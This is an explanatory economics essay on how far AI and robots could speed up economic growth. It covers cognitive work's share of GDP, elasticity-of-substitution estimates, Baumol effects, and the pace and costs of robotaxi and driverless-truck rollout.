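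Part of the reply is that growth can be fast without people consuming everything the economy produces. In the industrial calculation, the economy still doubles every two to three years when people consume half the output. Erdil and Besiroglu add that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times over, so people would take a while to run out of things to want. Governments might also keep building for military reasons, or to avoid falling behind. If two equally large countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other consumed half its output, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. But none of this guarantees customers, and investors will pay for more robot factories only as long as they expect to find buyers.

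### Diminishing returns again

The foundation mainly criticizes the equation Y = AK, which assumes that 1 percent more capital always yields exactly 1 percent more output. If it yields even slightly less, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades, as it does in an economy that needs workers. Land could cause this, since robots can't make more of it. GATE can optionally include such a fixed input, and Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's results hold only if AI can also make up for scarce materials, space and energy.

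Diminishing returns can take a long time to slow growth, though. In the earlier example, the capital stock grows by 25 percent a year. If 1 percent more capital yields only 0.9 percent more output, the stock still grows by 19 percent a year when it is ten times as large, and by 14 percent when it is a hundred times as large. Diminishing returns of this size rule out infinite growth but allow decades of growth above 4 percent. Growth would slow much sooner if the fixed input were hard to replace.

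Better technology could offset them. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32 percent. On that estimate, growth keeps accelerating as long as 1 percent more capital yields more than 0.68 percent more output. The foundation replies that ideas are getting harder to find. Research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, and the 0.32 figure would probably shrink towards zero as research expanded. But that figure already reflects falling research productivity, and a research workforce that grew by 25 percent a year would double about every three years, much faster than research productivity halves. No one knows whether the estimate would hold for a research effort thousands of times larger than any in history.

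The foundation also doubts that laws, property rights and government offices could cope with such rapid change. China managed about 10 percent a year by adopting methods that richer countries already used, which is easier than growing that fast at the technological frontier. The foundation forecasts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, until the economy has adopted the technology and growth slows again. It struggles to imagine growth ever staying at 30 percent a year, but its arguments don't rule out ten years at 4 percent.

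## How much of GDP is services, software and physical work

Robots can speed up growth only in proportion to the physical work available to them, and official statistics don't measure that work directly. Statisticians sort the economy by industry, and almost every industry mixes physical and non-physical work. For example, steelmakers employ accountants and banks employ cleaners.

Industry figures measure value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it bought from other firms. If a restaurant sells a meal for $100 and spends $45 on ingredients, electricity and rent, its value added is $55, which covers wages and profit. Summing value added across the economy gives GDP without counting the same tomato three times, at the farm, the wholesaler and the restaurant.

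Private service industries produce a little over 70 percent of US GDP and government about 11 percent, which leaves about 17 percent for factories, building sites, farms and mines. Services, including government, make up nearly three quarters of value added in the euro area and about 57 percent in China.

These figures include physical work, so they don't measure the size of the digital economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported that private services grew by 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. According to DatasetIQ, a site that republishes the bureau's data, that category includes power companies, shops, trucking, warehouses, hospitals, hotels and restaurants as well as software and banking. Cleaning offices, changing a car's brakes and washing patients all count as services.

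### Which jobs people could do from home

In the first months of the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified almost 1,000 American occupations by whether they could be done from home. They used government surveys that ask workers what their jobs involve, and ruled out an occupation if it met any one of 15 conditions. These included most workers spending most of their time walking, or handling objects, driving vehicles or dealing directly with the public being very important to the job.

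By this test, people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46 percent of all wages. The table shows the wage figures for each industry and its approximate share of GDP in 2023. The GDP shares add up to 98 percent because of rounding, and they usually change by only a few tenths of a point a year.

| Industry | Share of GDP | Share of its pay in jobs people could do at home |
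|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services, head offices | 10% | 86% |
| Finance and insurance | 7% | 85% |
| Information (software, telecoms, media) | 5% | 80% |
| Private education | 1% | 71% |
| Wholesale trade | 6% | 67% |
| Real estate and rental | 14% | 54% |
| Government | 11% | 47% |
| Office support, cleaning and waste services | 3% | 43% |
| Repair, personal and other services | 2% | 43% |
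| Utilities | 2% | 41% |
| Mining | 1% | 37% |
| Manufacturing | 10% | 36% |
| Arts and entertainment | 1% | 36% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3% | 25% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8% | 24% |
| Construction | 4% | 22% |
| Retail trade | 6% | 22% |
| Farming | 1% | 13% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 3% | 7% |

Four service industries (transport, health care, retail, and hotels and restaurants) produce about 20 percent of GDP, and at least three quarters of their pay goes to people who must work on site. Even in manufacturing, over a third of wages go to designers, managers, buyers and others who could work from home.

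Real estate is large in the table mainly because it includes rent, even the rent that homeowners would pay if they didn't own their homes. The 54 percent covers agents and property managers. AI can help with their work, such as drafting leases, but tenants still need housing. Education looks tiny because the national accounts put public schools under government, whereas Dingel and Neiman count them with education. The table therefore understates how much of government's pay goes to jobs that people could do at home, if one accepts that teachers can work remotely.

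The estimated share of American jobs that can be done from home depends partly on how teachers are classified. Dingel and Neiman classed 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made sense when schools had closed and classes had moved online. Counting teachers as on-site workers would cut the share from 37 to about 31 percent.

The test also errs in the other direction, because it classifies each job as a whole. It counts a nurse's entire job as physical, including the hours spent writing notes. Another 14 percent of workers failed on a single condition, most often because they deal directly with the public. Some of them do work that software could take over, such as selling insurance across a counter.

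The work that people can do from home is the most that AI could take over without robots, as long as the jobs themselves stay the same. AI may not be able to replace people in all of it. For example, a manager can calm an angry client on a video call, but the client might not accept an AI system instead.

Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that people can do from home. Dingel and Neiman estimated the share at more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but less than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. In countries with less than a third of American income per person, as China had at the time, the share may be only half that of the United States. These estimates assume that an occupation involves the same work in every country, which is doubtful for farm managers, for example.

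### From wages to GDP

Multiplying each industry's two figures in the table and adding the results suggests that about half of GDP comes from remote-capable work. This is too high for most purposes because it counts each industry's buildings, machines and patents as if they were remote workers, and about 40 percent of GDP is income from such capital. A safer method multiplies the cognitive share of pay by labour's share of GDP.

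| How to count cognitive work | Share of pay | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs people could do at home, without teachers | about 40% | 24% |
| All jobs people could do at home | 46% | 28% |
| Jones and Tonetti's assumption | 50% | 33% |
| All management, professional, sales and office jobs (Korinek and colleagues) | 62% | 37% |

The first two rows and the last use a labour share of 60 percent, while Jones and Tonetti use two thirds. The first row also assumes that teachers earn the average wage. The 62 percent in the last row is a share of employees, so the share of pay is probably higher.

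Most of the gap between 46 and 62 percent comes from health and sales workers, whom Korinek and colleagues include in the cognitive group. Dingel and Neiman found that only 5 percent of health practitioners and 28 percent of sales workers could do their jobs from home. The lower figure is better for estimating how far growth can go without robots.

Cognitive work therefore makes up between a quarter and nearly two fifths of GDP, and the best single estimate is probably a little under 30 percent. Shares of work and shares of GDP are easy to confuse. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) says that in the extreme scenario AI does "nearly a third of the economy's work". That is correct as a share of the work people do, but those tasks account for only 18 percent of GDP.

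### The shares in the growth models

Jones and Tonetti's one-third share for cognitive labour is towards the upper end of this range. At σ = 0.3, they estimate that infinite cognitive labour would add 19 percent to GDP. That estimate would fall to 15 percent with a share of 28 percent and rise to 22 percent with a share of 37 percent. The choice of σ affects the estimate much more than either change.

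Jones and Tonetti's 2 percent for software is less reliable. They base it on the publishing industry, which includes companies that sell software and made up less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. In official statistics, custom software firms fall under professional services, and a bank's own programmers fall under finance. So 2 percent is reasonable for the software business but too low for all the work of writing code.

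The error doesn't change their conclusion much. If the correct share were 4 percent, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 4 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 2 percent at σ = 0.3. Better code could produce a large gain only if it also made other work cheaper, and then the relevant share would be that of the other work.

### If a fifth of the economy doubled its productivity

*From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 Korea Times column by the head of a research group at Oxford, calls double-digit growth "an illusion, if not a delusion". It argues that AI could boost manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, but that doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 percent.

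The 20 percent share is about right for the United States. Manufacturing is about 10 percent of GDP, finance and insurance 7 percent, and law firms 1 to 2 percent.

The 20 percent gain is harder to defend. It comes from adding up the extra output at today's prices (0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2). If factories and banks doubled their output while everyone else produced the same, those prices would hold only if customers were willing to take the extra loans and washing machines in place of haircuts and hospital care. Normally the prices of the plentiful things would fall, and the extra output would be worth less. The table gives the gain in GDP for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy.

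| σ | Workers and machines stay where they are | Workers and machines move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 17% | 20% |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between loans and goods, is below 1, moving some bankers to other work helps because customers value what they would produce there more than the extra loans. At σ = 1, customers spend the same shares of their income on loans and goods as before, so nobody needs to move. If nobody moves, the gain reaches 20 percent only if customers treat loans and goods as perfect substitutes.

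The column therefore overstates the gain, although it was meant to show how small the gain is. But the 13 percent figure assumes that the total stock of capital is fixed. If firms kept investing until the return on capital had fallen back to normal, the gain would rise to about 22 percent, according to a rough calculation with a capital share of 40 percent. The column's figure would then be nearly right, though the column doesn't mention this extra investment.

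A gain of that size, spread over ten years, would raise a country's annual GDP growth from 2 percent to almost 4 percent.

The estimate also depends on which sectors AI is assumed to improve. The author expects AI to do little for care, construction, hospitality and personal services, which is reasonable without robots, but those sectors make up less than a fifth of GDP. The 20 percent of GDP where the column assumes productivity doubles also leaves out software, consulting, engineering, accounting and wholesale trade, which together produce about another fifth and pay most of their wages to people who could work from home. If productivity doubled there too, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 25 percent instead of 11, assuming no workers changed sectors. But doubling productivity in manufacturing would take much more than AI on office computers, since nearly two thirds of its wages go to people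 who have to be on site.

### Why slow sectors take a growing share

Today's shares of GDP will change if AI makes some work much cheaper. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using live music as his example. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' wages have risen many times over. Orchestras have to pay more because musicians could otherwise take jobs in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with cars or clothes.

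Health care has the same problem on a much larger scale. A hospital must pay its nurses enough to keep them from leaving for office jobs, but washing and turning a patient takes about as long as it always has. American health spending has risen from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to about 18 percent now. (This is more than the 8 percent in the table because it includes drugs, equipment and everything else the health system buys from other industries.) The Baumol effect explains only part of the rise, because the population has also aged and doctors can treat many conditions they couldn't treat in 1960.

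Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 20 in care and 80 in everything else, all earning the same wage. Productivity in everything else grows about 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 years, while productivity in care never changes. People want the two in fixed proportions (σ = 0), so as they get richer they want more of both.

To keep the proportions the same, 33 of the 100 workers have to be in care after 35 years and 50 after 70. The economy grows by an average of about 1.5 percent a year in the first 35 years and 1.2 percent in the next 35, although technology outside care improves at the same rate throughout. At σ = 0.5 the shift is slower, and care reaches 26 percent of spending after 35 years and 33 percent after 70. At σ = 1 care's share stays at 20 percent.

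Computers have improved quickly, but their share of income has shrunk. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3 percent, even though vastly more computing power is in use, because prices fell faster than use grew.

AI could soften the effect in health care without any robots. About 24 percent of pay in health care goes to jobs that people could do from home, such as billing and scheduling. If AI halved the hours this work takes over ten years, the sector would need about 12 percent less labour, and its productivity would rise by about 1.3 percent a year. Nurses and doctors would also save time on their notes. But AI could also increase the demand for care. The Korea Times column argues that better drugs and diabetes management would let people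 live longer, while progress on dementia is much slower, so more of the workforce would have to care for the elderly.

Because the shares shift, AI has to improve faster and faster to keep GDP growing by 4 percent a year. If cognitive work is 28 percent of GDP and everything else keeps growing by 2 percent a year, the output of cognitive work has to grow by about 9 percent in the first year. Its price then falls, and with σ = 0.5 so does its share of spending. By the tenth year its share is about 12 percent, and its output has to grow by about 19 percent a year to keep GDP growth at 4 percent.

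Even an infinite amount of cognitive work would add only 39 percent to GDP, so it could keep the economy growing at 4 percent for about 16 years at most if everything else grows at 2 percent. This is a rough calculation that leaves out office workers moving into other jobs, which would make everything else grow faster.

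## How far cheap digital work can make up for scarce physical work

The 39 percent ceiling on what cognitive work alone could add to GDP holds only if σ, which measures how readily one kind of work replaces another, is 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, again assuming that cognitive work is 28 percent of GDP, everything else grows by 2 percent a year, and office workers don't move into other jobs.

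| σ | Rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive work | Years of 4 percent growth it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 16 |
| 0.7 | 115% | 38 |
| 0.9 | about 19-fold | about 150 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Ten years of 4 percent growth requires a σ of at least about 0.38, which is above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use but below the 0.5 in the model by Korinek and colleagues. If displaced office workers took other jobs, the numbers in every row would be higher, but the answer would still depend heavily on σ.

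### What economists have measured

Both models take σ from studies of something slightly different, mostly how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, used accounts for 61 private American industries from 1987 to 2021 and found an elasticity of around 0.5. Jones and Tonetti interpret his results as 0.4 to 0.5 and cite another recent study that found 0.5 to 0.7.

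Young also reviews two surveys of earlier work. The larger one collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, three quarters of them below 1. According to Young, it arrives at about 0.5 after correcting for journals' preference for striking results, while Jones and Tonetti cite it for a mean of 0.3. The lower figure may correct for more flaws in the original studies, but both are well below 1. The other survey covered only the United States and concluded that plausible values lie between 0.45 and 0.87.

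These estimates are less reliable than their number suggests, because the raw figures suggest a σ above 1. In Young's data, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose by only 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If new technology had raised the productivity of labour and capital at the same rate, σ would be about 1.9 (1.7/0.9). To get 0.5 from the same figures, labour's productivity must have risen about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, and capital's productivity must have fallen.

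Automation can explain a fall in capital's productivity, because when machines take over more tasks, the same stock of machines has to cover more work and each task gets less capital. The data alone can't show how much of the change came from technology and how much from easy substitution, as economists showed in the 1970s. Young separates the two by assuming that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital and of labour are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic" and tests how much his conclusions depend on it.

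### Why these estimates are only an upper limit

Suppose a laundry washes clothes with machines and folds them by hand, and wages go up. The laundry can sell more wash-only loads and fewer folded ones, which is substitution between tasks. It can also buy a folding machine, which moves a task from people to capital. The elasticity measured between machines and workers reflects both responses, but σ in the growth models covers only the first, so the measured elasticity is at least as large as σ.

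Jones and Tonetti use this argument to justify choosing a σ of 0.3, which is below most of the estimates. But an upper limit of 0.5 is equally consistent with a σ of 0.1 or 0.4, so 0.3 is their judgement rather than a measured value.

Korinek and colleagues trace their figure of 0.5 to a 2019 study of Danish manufacturers that adopted industrial robots. In it, the economist Anders Humlum estimated how easily three broad groups of workers can replace one another: production workers, tech workers such as engineers, and everyone else. This is closer to a comparison of physical and cognitive work, because production workers do mostly the former and engineers mostly the latter. But his estimate may not apply to other workplaces, such as hospitals or building sites.

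Korinek and colleagues also mention elasticity estimates above 1, such as the one by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel, who compared occupations. However, tasks can move between occupations. When bookkeepers become cheaper, a firm may give them some of its accountants' work. In the data, bookkeepers then appear to replace accountants, although the firm still needs the same tasks done. Far fewer tasks can move between bookkeepers and nurses, so an elasticity across many occupations probably overstates how well computer work can replace physical work.

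Taken together, these studies make a σ below 1 likely, but they don't settle whether it is above or below 0.38.

### What happened when computing became cheap

Computers provide a much larger test, because their price has fallen further than almost any other. As they became cheaper, their share of income should have risen if σ is above 1, stayed the same if σ is exactly 1, and fallen if σ is below 1. In American business, that share has fallen from its dot-com peak of 4.3 percent to 3 percent, which Jones takes as a sign of weak links.

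The size of the fall is harder to square with a σ of 0.3. If computers kept doing the same tasks, their share of income would follow the formula

new share / old share = (new price / old price)^(1−σ)

where the price is relative to prices in general. The table applies it to the 25 years since the peak, for two rates at which information technology might have become cheaper. The faster one is the rate at which computation itself gets cheaper, according to Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. The slower one is an assumption, and it may be nearer the truth for information technology as a whole, which includes software and equipment as well as raw computing power.

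| Fall in price | Total fall over 25 years | Share today if σ were 0.3 | σ that gives the actual 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 14-fold | 0.7% | 0.86 |
| Half every two years | 5,800-fold | 0.01% | 0.96 |

If σ were 0.3 and the list of tasks were fixed, computers would now earn almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that computers kept taking over new tasks and so earned income from more of the economy. That is plausible, since firms now use computers for payments, bookings and much else that clerks used to do. But the record then fits either a low σ with many new tasks or a σ just below 1 with few. It does show that a cheap digital input can keep a sizeable share of income for decades if people keep finding uses for it.

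European data also weaken the case for a low σ. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separates computers, software and other intellectual property from traditional capital in a panel of European countries. It finds an elasticity of substitution with labour below 1 for traditional capital and above 1 for digital and intellectual capital. Like the laundry example, the second estimate mixes two responses, so it is only an upper limit on σ between tasks, which could still be below 1. But an upper limit above 1 does not support choosing 0.3.

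### How better decisions save physical work

Cheap digital work can reduce the lifting, driving and building needed for a given result, though it can't do those physical tasks itself. Better routing saves trips, better process control reduces the number of scrapped parts, and a remote diagnosis can spare a patient a journey and free an appointment room. A better-designed product can do the same job with fewer parts to make and assemble.

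Two savings have been measured in Amazon's warehouses. Robots' travel time fell by 10 percent, and the Robin sorting arm's failed grasps fell by about a fifth.

Robin, Amazon's package-sorting arm, already succeeded more than 92 percent of the time, so cutting its failures by a fifth has increased the number of grasps it completes by only 1.6 percent. Software that never failed would add only another 6.7 percent. After that, Amazon could sort more packages only with a faster arm or more arms.

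The amount of work now wasted limits savings of this kind. If a share w of physical work is wasted, eliminating the waste multiplies output by 1/(1 − w). A factory that scraps 5 percent of its parts can gain about 5 percent. A drug company whose trials fail nine times out of ten could in principle get ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials, if AI could tell in advance which drugs would work. Better decisions therefore help most where much physical work is now wasted, as in drug testing.

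Remote diagnosis can replace a physical visit entirely. A clinic that moves half its appointments online needs half as many appointment rooms, and an online appointment can get cheaper as fast as the software behind it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, for a particular kind of work depends largely on whether anyone can find a digital version of it.

### When more intelligence stops helping

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu modeled this limit. They use the term "effector" for anything that changes the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence determines how effectors are used. Once an effector works at its physical limit, more intelligence adds nothing, a condition they call intelligence saturation.

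Kording and Marinescu's model has two sectors. The intelligence sector does all the work that people could do virtually, using workers and AI, which replace each other easily. The physical sector uses workers and ordinary machines, which replace each other less easily. Workers move freely between the sectors, and the two outputs are combined into one final product. They count surgery, classroom teaching and speaking in court as physical because someone has to be there in person, even though these jobs take a lot of thought.

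If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the digital and physical sectors is below 1, total output levels off at a multiple of what the physical sector produces, however much digital work grows. If σ is above 1, the economy can keep growing even if physical production never increases.

In the baseline model, automating intelligence tasks first raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive, and then lowers them, because so many workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation and level off sometime after AI has taken over the whole intelligence sector. A higher σ raises output but makes wages fall more steeply once most intelligence tasks are automated.

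Intelligence saturates in the model because Kording and Marinescu choose a σ below 1, so the model doesn't show that this happens in the real economy. They take their value of σ from a study of how manufacturers replace workers with machines, so it has the same weakness as the value Jones and Tonetti use.

They also offer separate evidence, some of it weak. People with very high IQs don't earn proportionately more, but we can't infer much from differences between people about the effect of adding a million AI workers. Danish workers saved about 3 percent of their time by using chatbots, but those were early chatbots. The better evidence is that computers improved enormously, yet added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak.

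Kording thinks the case for a low σ is mostly common sense. He told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace.

### What the critics get right

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that Jones and Tonetti's model is unlikely to change an AI optimist's mind, because it would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He suggests five changes but admits that suggesting them is much easier than building the new models.

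In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines for all tasks at the same rate, whereas real firms would choose to put their research into whatever has become the bottleneck, because that is where the profits are. This is a fair criticism, but high prices don't guarantee inventions. Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, found that in high-income countries buildings became more expensive as equipment became cheaper. He attributes about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to productivity in construction, which fell even though builders had good reason to find better methods.

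Coey would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that the model could include AI improving itself. That would make cognitive work cheaper sooner. With σ below 1, the economy would reach the ceiling sooner, but the ceiling would not rise unless the better AI also improved robots or found digital versions of physical tasks.

His suggestion to add digital workers as a third input, next to people and machines, changes less than it seems to. The model already lets machines replace people completely within each task, so a digital worker is in effect a very good machine that firms can add quickly but that still can't do tasks that require a body.

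Coey has a stronger argument when he doubts that numbers from the past 40 years or more will stay the same. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, research could become more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the feedback from growth to research is just below the level at which growth explodes, so even a small boost to research could raise it past that level. So far, as Coey says, the evidence for such a boost is mostly anecdotal.

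His last point bears most directly on physical work. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better computer never improves the person's own work. But an electrician may finish a repair sooner if an AI system reads the wiring plans and suggests where the fault is. Jones and Tonetti could reply that finding the fault and pulling the cable are separate tasks, and that AI has taken over one of them. Either way, the electrician saves the same amount of time, and the job still takes at least as long as pulling the cable.

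The blogger who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 argues in a July 2026 post that σ stops mattering once robots can do the remaining human tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's equations show he is right. He also points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

Two of his other claims are weaker. He blames the slow growth in the model almost entirely on the low σ, but Jones and Tonetti's much faster simulation uses the same σ, so how fast machines improve matters at least as much. He also expects AI's rapid progress on computer tasks to carry over to physical ones, because robots mainly need more computing, more data and ordinary engineering. Evidence from computer tasks can't confirm that forecast.

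### Whether σ could rise

Kording and Marinescu note that digital work would become a better substitute for physical work over time if technology turned physical tasks into virtual ones. New kinds of machine can also make physical work easier to replace. Adachi (2024) estimates in *Robots and Wage Polarization* that industrial robots replace American production workers more readily than other capital goods do.

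Jones and Tonetti would describe the same change differently. In their model, a video appointment is a new procedure for the old task of examining a patient. Machines get better at that task or take it over, and σ doesn't change. The choice of description matters little for growth. If digital methods took over a tenth of the part of GDP that isn't cognitive work today, the gain from unlimited digital work would rise from 39 to 54 percent at σ = 0.5, and from 15 to 20 percent at σ = 0.3.

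However, σ could be lower for large changes than for small ones. Economists estimate it from small changes, such as wages rising by a percent or two a year relative to the cost of machines. Cheap AI could be a far larger change, and firms will make the easy substitutions first.

Suppose an economy has two equally large industries, publishing and nursing homes, and cognitive work makes up 30 percent of costs in each. Digital work easily replaces physical work in publishing (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 2) but hardly does in nursing homes (σ = 0.3). If cognitive work becomes free, publishing can produce any amount, while nursing homes can produce only about 17 percent more because they still need people to lift patients. If customers don't readily substitute one industry's output for the other's (σ = 0.5) and physical workers stay where they are, GDP rises to about 2.3 times its old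 level and stops there. A small fall in the price of cognitive work would not reveal this limit. The economy would respond as if σ were 1.15, the average of the two industries, which would imply that cheap cognitive work could raise output without limit.

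## How fast self-driving vehicles can spread, and what they would add

Software has come closer to completely taking over driving than any other physical job. The movements are simple, traffic follows rules, and once a company's driving software is good enough, the company can copy it onto every vehicle it builds. If cheap AI can spread quickly into any physical work, it should spread quickly into driving.

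### Vehicles with nobody on board

Companies call vehicles "autonomous" whether or not they carry a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. A vehicle with a safety driver saves no labour, because someone still spends the whole shift in it.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service without safety drivers. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In early October 2026 it had over 4,000 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026).

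The service is less widespread than the number of cities suggests. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together have more than 2,600 of the cars, while Denver and San Antonio have a few dozen each. The service areas total about 4,000 square kilometres, roughly 1.5 percent of the country's urban land.

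Waymo's growth in California has slowed too. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state regulator data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides dipped over the summer while the fleet kept growing. From July to September, 47.9 percent of the miles its cars drove in California had no rider aboard.

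Tesla is far behind Waymo. Its taxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million, against Waymo's 270 million. In early October Texas had authorised 589 Tesla cars: 420 Model Ys and 169 Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel. UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026) reports that the service mostly keeps to slower roads in parts of six metropolitan areas, and that its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry safety drivers because California requires them.

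The Chinese search company Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides on its Apollo Go service in the last quarter of 2025 and 3.2 million, or about 250,000 a week, in the following quarter. It then switched to reporting distances. Baidu says Apollo Go's cars had driven 350 million kilometres autonomously by August, about two thirds of them fully driverless. It reports 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) for July to September, less than half of what Waymo drives in a quarter.

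Two smaller Chinese companies are also growing. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a fleet of 2,768 taxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July. Both figures count the whole fleet and may include cars with staff on board.

Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Aurora Innovation, the American leader, has driven more than 500,000 driverless miles since it began commercial service in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* That is about what five long-haul trucks drive in a year. For part of that time, an observer rode in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request but did not drive. Aurora's trucks run on fixed routes such as the highway between Dallas and Houston. Volvo and the start-up Waabi are still testing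 on that road, and Kodiak planned to start driverless runs there for IKEA by the end of the year, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*.

### What people forecast ten years ago

In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would almost end in big American cities by 2025. Ford planned to have driverless cars in commercial ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

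In 2021 the public could hail a driverless car in only one part of America, a group of Phoenix suburbs. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo provides about 3 percent as many rides as Lyft alone did in 2024, when nearly all Lyft rides had human drivers. Tesla's count in Texas is still in the hundreds.

Self-driving trucks have seemed close to widespread use for about a decade, as *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes. Many of the companies working on them failed in the early 2020s, even though trucking had looked easier to automate, since most of the job is following a known highway.

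The forecasters underestimated the remaining work because cars could already handle nearly every mile. A car that can handle 99.9 percent of miles still encounters something it can't handle once every thousand miles, or about once a month for an ordinary driver.

Driverless cars now work, which they didn't when the early forecasts were made, so ten years of missed forecasts don't prove that the next ten will be slow. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars drive about 200 million, or one mile in every 16,500. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year, driverless cars would reach a tenth of all American miles in about 11 years. If it grew by 50 percent a year, as Waymo's rides in California did, that would take about 18 years.

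### What sets the pace

The price of the vehicle is no longer the main obstacle for taxis. Tesla charges $29,990 for a Cybercab plus $299 a month for the software, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). With the purchase price spread over five years, the total is about $9,600 a year, compared with around $40,000 for a human driver working one shift a day. Private buyers can't yet use the car as a taxi, though. Tesla expects to let the first customer cars join its taxi network, without supervision, around the second quarter of 2027, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026).

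Pony AI cut the cost of the parts in its self-driving kit by 70 percent with the latest generation, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). In Guangzhou and Shenzhen, each car now earns more than it costs to run. Those running costs exclude research, head office and expansion into new cities, and the company still had an adjusted operating loss of 391 million yuan in the third quarter.

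In each new area, employees drive the streets to map them, and specialists then test the cars before riders can book one. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

New services also start small. Waymo opened in Nashville in April with about 60 square miles and in San Diego in September with about 50, then widened both areas in October (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). But opening in several cities at once is getting easier. San Diego, Denver and Tampa all opened at the same time, after tens of thousands of people had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Weather may be a harder problem, since most of Waymo's cars work in places where it seldom snows, and Denver, where winters are snowy,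 had only dozens of them.

Proving that self-driving cars are safe takes many miles of driving. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That 82 percent reduction, measured over 271 million miles, is too large to be due to chance. Deaths are much rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles for American drivers. Average drivers would have caused only three or four over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Aurora's trucks have driven half a million miles so far, too few to tell us anything about fatal crashes, which happen once in tens of millions of miles.

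Remote staff are a smaller cost than they may appear. In California, a Waymo car stops for help from a remote employee about once every 200 miles. That came to roughly 1,760 stops a day from July to September. If each took two minutes, about three people on duty could have handled them on average, though a company needs more for busy hours. But the rate per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so the number of helpers grows with the fleet. People also have to clean, charge and repair the cars.

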